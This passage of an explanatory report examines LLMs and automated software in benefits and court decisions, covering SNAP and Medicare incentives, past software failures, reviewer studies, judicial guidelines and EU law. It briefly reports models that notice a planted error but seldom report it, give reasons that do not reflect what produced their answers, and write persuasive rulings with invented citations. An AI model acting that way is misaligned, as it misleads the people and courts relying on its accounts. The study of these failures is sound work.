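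Amy Perez, one of the trial's authors, told Gizmodo that states should adopt such tools only after showing that they are "as good as or better than a human". In Colorado, whether the model met that standard depended on whether the researchers compared it with the people who had originally handled the claims or with those who took part in the trial.

### Checking food-assistance cases

States also use AI to check claims for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food. These systems flag cases where a payment may be wrong, and officials say people still make the decisions.

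It is unclear whether any of these systems contains an LLM, and a program could do the checks described here without reading a regulation. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, describes Michigan's system, MiCARA, as a combination of AI and fixed rules that looks for inconsistencies before the state approves a case. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), it runs on Vertex AI, the Google platform that Nevada uses for its appeals. Customers can build generative AI on that platform, but also older kinds of machine learning. Michigan's department says it does not use "public-facing generative AI" for cases, which doesn't rule out a private version. Nevada and West Virginia have bought a product from the software company SAS, and Nevada's version gives potential errors a risk score. Florida has budgeted $4 million for machine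 learning. Stratman reports in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits* that New York City uses a tool it developed with McKinsey to look for mismatched calculations.

Michigan's MiCARA tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per case reviewed. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags error-free cases. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the ACLU asks for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language. It has also filed a public-records request. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards in other states either.

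States are buying these tools because of a new penalty for payment errors. The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6 per cent will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, and 35 states could have to pay a share based on that year's figures. SAS mentioned the 6 per cent threshold when it announced its contract with Nevada.

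The error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people whom the state turned away. Suppose 1,000 households have doubtful claims, and 700 of them are eligible. If the state approves them all, it makes 300 payments that count as errors. If it denies them all, the claims add nothing to the error rate, although 700 eligible households go without help. The penalty therefore gives states an incentive to refuse people whose eligibility is hard to establish, but not to cut everybody's benefits, since underpayments count as errors.

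The penalty can influence how officials interpret the rules even if no one tells them to let it. For the two flatmates who share dinners but buy their own breakfasts, an official has to decide what "customarily" means before working out what they should receive. To avoid the penalty, an agency could demand receipts, treat a missing one as a failure to cooperate, and refuse the claim without deciding what the word means. It could also instruct an LLM to do the same, or set the threshold of a simpler program so that it flags more cases. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* argues that a programme isn't successful if it is "accurate" but fails to reach those who need it.

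The checks could also help claimants. Michael Ryan, a finance writer whom Blake interviewed, thinks catching paperwork mistakes early could reduce delays, provided a person can quickly correct the software's errors. An agency would need to run the checks on denials as well as approvals to get the full benefit.

### Medicare's payments for denials

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI in its payment decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026) describes the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began on 1 January 2026 in Texas, New Jersey, Oklahoma, Ohio, Washington and Arizona. It will run for six years and could affect nearly 6.5 million patients. Doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some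 knee surgery, must now ask in advance. Private companies use AI to assess whether the treatment is medically necessary, and a qualified clinician must review every denial.

"Medically necessary" is a standard, so someone has to judge whether a patient's pain and history meet it. It is not publicly known whether an LLM plays any part in that judgment. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued the government for records, obtained about 1,000 pages of contracts, reports and complaints, but found that little was known about the companies' AI. It published more than 800 further pages in October. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) presents those pages as evidence for stronger legal limits on automated decisions.

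According to the records, the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they deny a request, unless an appeal reverses the denial. EFF puts the share at up to 20 per cent. A low score for accuracy and speed reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

A company that denied 100 requests for treatment costing $5,000 each would earn $100,000 at the maximum share. If 30 of the denials were wrong but doctors appealed and won in only ten cases, it would keep $90,000, or $81,000 after the largest quality penalty. That includes money from 20 wrongful denials that nobody overturned. Approving the same requests would earn it nothing from this part of its pay. Even if every reviewer were honest, the company could become stricter over time, because its engineers would have more reason to fix errors that let doubtful treatments through than errors that block justified ones.

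Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The denials were not necessarily wrong, because Medicare chose these treatments for their high risk of waste and fraud. Supporters of the programme also have a serious argument about cost, since care that did patients little or no good cost Medicare up to $5.8 billion in 2022, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare's new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*.

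The delays are harder to defend. The companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days, and doctors reported patients crying in pain. Another company, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. So for a time, whether a request got a real assessment depended on the state where the patient lived.

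Medicare could remove much of the problem by paying the companies the same fee for every request, having independent clinicians recheck a random sample of approvals and denials, and penalizing both kinds of mistake equally. This would cost more to run, but the rechecks would show how often the companies wrongly deny treatment, which can't be learned from counting successful appeals.

### Errors in conventional software

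Software was wrongly denying benefits long before LLMs existed. In 2013 Michigan introduced an unemployment system called MiDAS, which accused more than 40,000 people of fraud in about two years. The state demanded roughly five times what they had received in benefits. The auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud.

States Newsroom reports that MiDAS treated any discrepancy in the data as fraud, however small, gave people ten days to respond, and averaged their income over time instead of looking at individual pay cheques. Suppose a cook earned $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week period, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the remaining nine weeks. Averaging assigns $200 to each of the 13 weeks, which makes the nine truthful reports appear false.

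Treating a discrepancy as fraud is a bad interpretation, because people make mistakes on forms. Somebody had built it into the system and applied it to everyone. An LLM might well do better, because it could read the cook's explanation and recognise an ordinary layoff. But it could also produce a fluent argument that the cook was dishonest, which a busy official might find more persuasive than a flag with no explanation. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people falsely accused by MiDAS, argues that companies writing such programs are in effect writing regulations, with the aim of saving as much money as possible.

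More recent errors involve Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* describes the case of Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease. In 2025 she applied for a programme that covers disabled people who work. The state denied her application, saying that she was not disabled and earned too much. Medicaid should count only half of what some people with disabilities earn. Noon's lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks the computer system failed to register the disability and so used the wrong income formula, although the state already had the necessary information. Noon paid for her medicines herself until the state reversed the denial in January 2026.

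Neither Michigan nor Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, accepts that the system has a general problem with disability claims. But in Tennessee, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution. The plaintiffs had said that the state's Deloitte-built system did not reliably check whether they qualified for benefits because of a disability.

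An agency can correct a faulty rule in conventional code once somebody finds it, as with the old expert systems. Michigan had been enrolling some disabled people in a plan that covers little beyond family planning, and in January 2025 it changed the system to require that every other kind of coverage be considered first. With an LLM, a new version of the model may bring back an error the agency thought it had fixed. Still, the advantage of conventional code is smaller in practice than in theory. KFF Health News reports that states and Deloitte turn policy into code out of public view, so it can be hard to know who is at fault. Repairs often cost states far more than the original contract, which can delay corrections.

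### How often people get it wrong

Supporters of AI in benefits offices can point to errors and delays in human decisions. Magesh and colleagues cite federal figures that 44 per cent of SNAP denials are incorrect, and an estimate that the Labor Department's workers' compensation system has an error rate of 20 to 40 per cent. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for the result of a disability appeal, and by one estimate 7 per cent of them died waiting.

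| What was measured | Who or what decided | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP denials | Staff and conventional software | 44% |
| Federal workers' compensation decisions | Mostly staff | 20–40% |
| Private Medicare insurers' refusals of advance approval | Insurers, by various methods | 13% |
| SNAP payments, 2025 | Staff and conventional software | 10.62% |
| MiDAS fraud findings that auditors reviewed | Conventional software | 93% |
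| Nevada's draft appeal decisions | LLM | At most 10% under the contract, as judged by staff |

The rows measure different things, so the last column does not show that Nevada's tool makes the best decisions in the country. The 44 per cent comes from a measure that includes procedural errors, so some of those households were probably ineligible. The 93 per cent is a share of accusations, not of all claims. The figure for Nevada is a contractual target, and the people who judge whether the tool has met it may overlook its mistakes. Several of the "human" figures also include software errors, since staff rely on systems like Michigan's to apply the income rules. A fair comparison would give the same claims to staff and to the model and have independent reviewers mark both sets of decisions without knowing which was which, as in Colorado.

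Even so, the figures suggest that an LLM might do more good looking for wrongful denials than looking for fraud. Suppose a checker catches half of all wrong decisions and falsely flags 10 per cent of correct ones. If it reviews 1,000 denials of which 440 are wrong, it will find 220 of them and raise 56 false alarms, so about 80 per cent of its flags will be right. If it looks for fraud in 1,000 cases of which ten are fraudulent, it will catch five and raise 99 false alarms, so about 95 per cent of its flags will fall on innocent people. A state that used the checker to review denials would feed more eligible families, but this would not reduce any penalty it owed under the new SNAP rules.

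## Who answers for a machine's interpretation

Some critics would object to letting an LLM settle what benefit rules mean even if tests showed that it decided claims more accurately than an agency's staff. Their objection is about authority. They argue that whoever settles the meaning of a binding text holds part of the power to make the rule, and that this power is legitimate when a person who answers for it gives the reasons they acted on. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and a hurried official's signature does not solve that problem.

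Each step of the argument has a serious objection. Most people want a correct decision soon and may not mind who makes it. Clerks already draft opinions for judges, and judges rationalise too. A consistent machine may also be easier to audit than hundreds of officials.

### The power in a reading

In the case of the Colorado care worker who quit because of unsafe staffing, suppose the law doesn't specify how many patients one carer can safely look after at night. An adjudicator who finds that twelve was too many has decided that worker's claim. If colleagues follow the decision, the adjudicator has also set a limit for everyone who leaves a nursing home because of unsafe staffing.

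A textualist can reply that the legislature made the rule and the reader only applies it. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run model called "Judge.AI" applies them. The model also gives advisory opinions, so the care worker could have asked it before quitting. Kieffaber argues that anyone who takes textualism seriously must welcome such a system.

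The proposal looks better in light of how inconsistent human judges can be. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research that found extreme variation among judges in asylum and immigration cases, even when courts assigned the cases at random. Some judges also seem to fall for the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to rule one way because they have just done so.

But in this example the text leaves the care worker's question open. Judge.AI's answer, whether twelve or some other number, would presumably depend on how its developers trained it, and would then apply to the whole country. Legislators could overrule it by amending the law, as they can with judges. Kieffaber's proposal works best where the law's wording is clear, but in those cases whoever interprets the law has little power to abuse.

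A claimant with no income may sensibly prefer a machine's answer today to a person's answer in two months. This is a good reason to let software approve clear claims immediately, but a weaker reason to let it refuse claims, because a wrongly refused claimant still has to wait for somebody to correct the mistake.

### Reasons from the person who decides

In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that some officials have a "duty to reason", which they can breach by letting someone else write their reasons. The argument relies on the connection between writing and thinking. A judge who starts to write up a conclusion may find that the reasoning behind it is flawed, a problem that an official who receives a finished draft may never discover. Dooling applies the duty even to officials who edit the draft, because a busy editor tends to accept its framing.

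In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling reports that American regulators have a stronger legal duty than judges to put their reasons in writing. Judges often write opinions when no law requires it. But a court reviewing a regulation must be able to see how the agency reasoned from the evidence to its decision, as the regulatory blog Notice & Comment explains.

An obvious objection is that officials have never written everything they sign. *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, which covers 42 states, reports that law clerks write most of these courts' opinions. *How Should a Judge Be?* (2016) describes federal appeals judges who edit their clerks' drafts rather than write their own, and others who also delegate some management to a senior clerk. If a judge may sign a clerk's draft, it is not clear why a model's draft should be worse.

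Dooling replies in part that clerks' drafts are a problem too. The duty is looser for agencies, because a regulation is the work of the whole agency and a cabinet secretary need not write it. But Dooling counts an AI system as an outsider, like a lobbyist, which is hard to defend when the agency runs the model itself and writes its instructions. The better distinction between staff and an AI system is that a supervisor can ask a staff member why a draft leaves out an exception, and can hold that person responsible for the omission.

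In Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, the law professor Orin Kerr describes judicial opinions as exercises of government power and the single judge's signature as just a convention. If he is right, who decided the case matters more than who wrote the opinion. A judge who studies the file and chooses the result before a clerk writes the opinion has decided the case, but a judge who first learns of the issue from the draft may not have, whether a clerk or a model wrote it.

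### Judges who rationalise

Models' explanations can be incomplete. In the experiments by Nunes and colleagues, models' written reasoning seldom mentioned a rule's purpose, although the purpose affected their answers. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) accepts that an AI judge's explanation might not match what produced its decision, but thinks the same is true of people, such as a judge who reacts to a witness and then looks for an explanation that will persuade others. He therefore proposes evaluating a human or AI judge's opinions and ignoring how the judge arrived at them.

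His test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten ordinary judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because it would mostly replace ordinary ones.

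Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness because experts disagree about which answers are correct, but each can tell whether an argument has convinced them. The program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result with the most persuasive opinion. It would begin by drafting for human judges. If they rarely needed to revise its drafts, the legal system could promote it to judge, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. Volokh adds that this would generally require constitutional changes and protection against hacking.

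The test's weakness is that an opinion can persuade by leaving something out. Suppose the care worker had sent the manager two emails about staffing, and an opinion denying benefits never mentions them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact or precedent. A reader can check a citation against the record, but can find an omission only by redoing the work. Volokh's panel would therefore need the whole file and time to study it. Developers who built a program to persuade would also be training it for the test, so the panel would learn less from a pass about the program's other qualities.

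Expert readers can resist some persuasive writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee thought non-experts could mistake GPT-4.1's rulings for professional work, and called this "deceptive fluency". But the committee noticed that the models' rulings named the wrong judicial panels and cited a provision that does not exist. This supports Volokh's choice of experienced judges for the panel, though today's models would make fewer mistakes this obvious.

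Grimmelmann and colleagues object to judging a ruling by its written opinion alone, because they think its legitimacy comes from the reasoning behind it. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) objects even to a program that accurately predicts what a good judge would decide, because its predictions would come from correlations such as patterns of syntax.

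Sincerity may matter less than either side assumes. As Volokh notes, most judges refuse to discuss their past decisions, so the public rarely learns why they ruled as they did. But written reasons still commit the judge who gives them. If an adjudicator writes that twelve patients was too many, the next claimant can quote the decision and demand the same treatment. A model's reasons do not affect its next answer unless someone includes them in the prompt.

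Models do have one advantage over judges, because an auditor can run the same case again with one fact changed. A judge would remember the case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, ran 155 debt cases through an LLM-based assistant eight times, changing the defendant's name to suggest a different race or gender. The average difference in accuracy between groups was always below one percentage point. An audit like this can reveal bias across many cases, but the care worker would not learn from it why the claim failed.

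### Questions the parties never saw

Judge Newsom published his questions to chatbots only in his finished opinions, so the parties could not respond to them before the ruling. Scher (2025), in *Beyond Words*, argues that consulting an LLM may be an improper private communication. US judges may not initiate or consider "ex parte" communications about a pending case. The term traditionally means contact with one side in the other's absence, but Scher prefers a broader reading that also covers contact with outsiders such as law professors.

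Scher gives two reasons for treating a chatbot as an outsider rather than a reference book. The first is that two people seldom get the same reply from an LLM, whereas everyone who opens an online article sees the same text. The second is that a judge consults an LLM by conversing with it. Good intentions would not excuse a judge for doing so. West Virginia's highest court held that a judge's phone call to a medical centre was improper, even though the judge made it to speed up a dispute over an injured child's insurance money.

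Judges may obtain written advice from a disinterested expert on the law if they let the parties respond. Scher doubts that ChatGPT qualifies, because its developers did not train it on enough case law and it may miss recent rulings. This objection is weaker for legal products that search current cases. A judge could also reply that software has no stake in the result and that search engines personalise their results too.

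A court can deal with the unfairness without settling this classification. Before ruling, a judge can send the parties the prompt, the reply and the model's version, and invite comments. The side the reply goes against could then point out, for example, that a reworded question produces the opposite answer.

Scher's experiment suggests why this would be useful. He tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, on eight disputes from a federal appeals court, rewording each question 100 times. In four of the eight, the model's answers implied a different view from the court's on whether the text was ambiguous. In one, it apparently read a definition of officers who may "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests" as requiring all three powers. The sample is small, and Scher measured ambiguity indirectly, by how confident the model was in one reading.

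### What reviewers catch

An official who carefully checks a model's work could supply the judgment that critics find missing. The best evidence on legal review comes from the Los Angeles debt cases. A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, so nobody may be there to point out mistakes. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases with default judgments and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 per cent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 per cent needed corrected paperwork before judgment.

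The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on a case, and the average file has 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, though six had serious defects. These reviewers worked without AI, so a human signature already did not guarantee a proper check.

The researchers then trained 66 law students and gave them up to ten minutes per case. In half of the reviews, students used an assistant built on GPT-4.1 that recommended a finding on each legal requirement and quoted passages from the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. The table converts the reported detection rates into numbers of files.

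| Type of defect | Faulty files | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Should have reduced the award | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Needed an amended filing | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few on points that unaided students had judged correctly. Both groups caught only half of the six files that failed to prove who owned the debt. The assistant quoted the relevant passages, which made its advice easy to check, and most of the requirements were factual. The results are less reassuring for a draft that interprets a disputed phrase, because no quotation can show that the interpretation is right.

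The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Nevada's sign-off procedure similarly makes it more effort for a referee to disagree with the draft, because disagreement triggers an investigation.

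Reviewers who check only the answers that the model is unsure of can miss errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three systems on 60 cases in Indian contract law. ChatGPT was wrong with high confidence in 4 of them, Perplexity in 9 and Meta AI in 19.

A second model can help with checking, but it may not report the errors it finds. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges and received a lawyer's submission containing a planted error. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9 per cent), but with ordinary instructions they named and rejected it in only 9 per cent. Stating the judge's obligation raised this to 25 per cent. A ruling that avoids an error without mentioning it may be correct, but the parties don't learn that one of them misled the court.

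Real review may take less time than overworked institutions fear. The research assistants who checked the Los Angeles cases averaged 14 minutes per case. Spending ten more minutes on each of the court's 30,000 annual requests would take 5,000 hours a year, the work of roughly three full-time lawyers. According to Notice & Comment, the Department of Government Efficiency's plan for repealing regulations allowed a person 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal. Notice & Comment argues that such a review would abdicate the agency's duty to deliberate. Regulations affect far more people than one debt case does, so 12 minutes was much too short.

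A reviewer should read the file and note a provisional answer before opening the draft. Otherwise the draft shapes which facts seem important. Rejecting a draft should take no more paperwork than accepting one. The agency should also plant errors and omissions in some drafts and measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20 false citations but only 6 of 20 missing facts, their signatures are good evidence that a draft's citations exist, but poor evidence that it includes all the relevant facts.

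### Faulty orders and new rules

Two US federal judges issued faulty AI-assisted orders in 2025. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a securities case after lawyers pointed out invented quotations and misdescribed precedents. An intern had used ChatGPT. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had paused a state law against diversity programmes in schools. The original order, which a clerk had used Perplexity to draft, named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, both judges said the drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

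Lawyers on the other side caught the errors by reading the orders closely. An unrepresented claimant might not have noticed them. The two judges answered for the orders by withdrawing or replacing them and explaining what had happened, but they gave the explanations only after outsiders asked.

Quebec's courts responded to a similar incident by limiting what judges may use AI for. In March 2026, La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited nonexistent cases (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, 2026). Guidelines dated 31 August reserve legal reasoning, the assessment of evidence and the choice of outcome for judges. They also make the judge responsible for every error: "No error can be attributed to the tool used."

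The *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* of the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec allow some secondary uses, such as finding information in a specified document or summarising testimony without interpreting it. The judge must check the result against the source. Judges should not upload draft judgments, even to correct the language. Under an optional checklist, judges write their own analysis before consulting the tool and keep a record of it, which is a sensible defence against being influenced by the tool's draft.

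The line between describing and interpreting will be hard to keep. A summary of the care worker's testimony has to leave something out, and omitting the two emails would affect the result. The guidelines are meant to prevent this by reserving decisions about relevance for the judge, but they are recommendations, and a judge's private use of AI tools would be hard to detect. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) says that several judges were already using such tools without oversight in 2024. The court then tested nine AI agents with 22 volunteer judges (*AI Pilot Project Report*, 2026).

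A litigant sued a Nevada state judge for damages, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling and that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act. On 12 August 2026 a federal court dismissed the suit, Reason reports. Judge Gloria Navarro held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and that judicial immunity protects judges from damages even when they act wrongly or maliciously. Navarro did not find that the allegation was true or that such delegation would be proper. The litigant could still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint.

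Immunity protects the judge from damages, but the decision can still be challenged. In a case over cancelled grants, another federal court rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT for how the grants were labelled. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* quotes the court's conclusion that "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes." Officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the reasons it generated. This seems the right rule for any institution, because otherwise an institution could avoid responsibility by using a model.

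### What European law requires

EU law gives people some rights before anything goes wrong. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. A benefits agency may make such decisions if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. If the basis is instead a contract or the person's consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

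Having officials sign the drafts might not exempt an agency from a rule on "solely" automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a benefits draft that officials nearly always accept. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result. A fluent justification that an LLM writes afterwards may not meet this requirement.

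The AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with systems that help judges. It exempts narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence the decision, but a draft ruling is unlikely to qualify. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight. Overseers must be able to override the output and must know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Agencies must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

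These high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. That right depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027. Until then, a claimant's main protections are the GDPR and national administrative law.

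The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, has guidelines for courts under which AI output is never binding and everyone has effective access to a human judge. These principles help only if the judge can do more than approve the output.

### Contesting a reading

Suppose an official signs a model's draft and the care worker loses. The worker first needs notice that a model took part, because nobody can challenge a machine's reading without knowing there was one. The notice should also specify whether the model summarised the evidence, interpreted the law or proposed the result. A general statement such as "We may use AI to improve our services" would not be enough.

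The worker also needs the exact version of the model and the text it was given, which includes the statute, any guidance the software retrieved, the standing instructions and the summary of the worker's own evidence. With these, a lawyer could discover that the search had found a repealed regulation or that the summary had left out the emails. The agency should also store the original output, because an updated model might not reproduce it. The agency may have to withhold other people's data and some security details, but not the rule it applied.

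The official who made the decision should give the reasons for it and address the worker's main argument. The reasons should be specific enough for the worker to dispute. If the official writes, "Twelve patients was within the normal range, and you did not complain before leaving," the worker can dispute the second point by producing the emails. "The evidence does not establish good cause" is too vague to answer in this way. The official should also be able to defend the reasons without asking the model to explain them.

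Finally, the worker needs an appeal to someone who reads the rule and the evidence afresh and reaches a provisional view before seeing the first decision or the model's draft. A second run of the same model would probably repeat a mistaken reading, and a court that must accept the official's findings of fact may be unable to correct an omission. In arbitration, where courts seldom correct a misreading, the parties would have to provide for such an appeal in their contract. An agency should also review a random sample of unappealed refusals in the same way, since many people who lose will not have the time, money or confidence to appeal.
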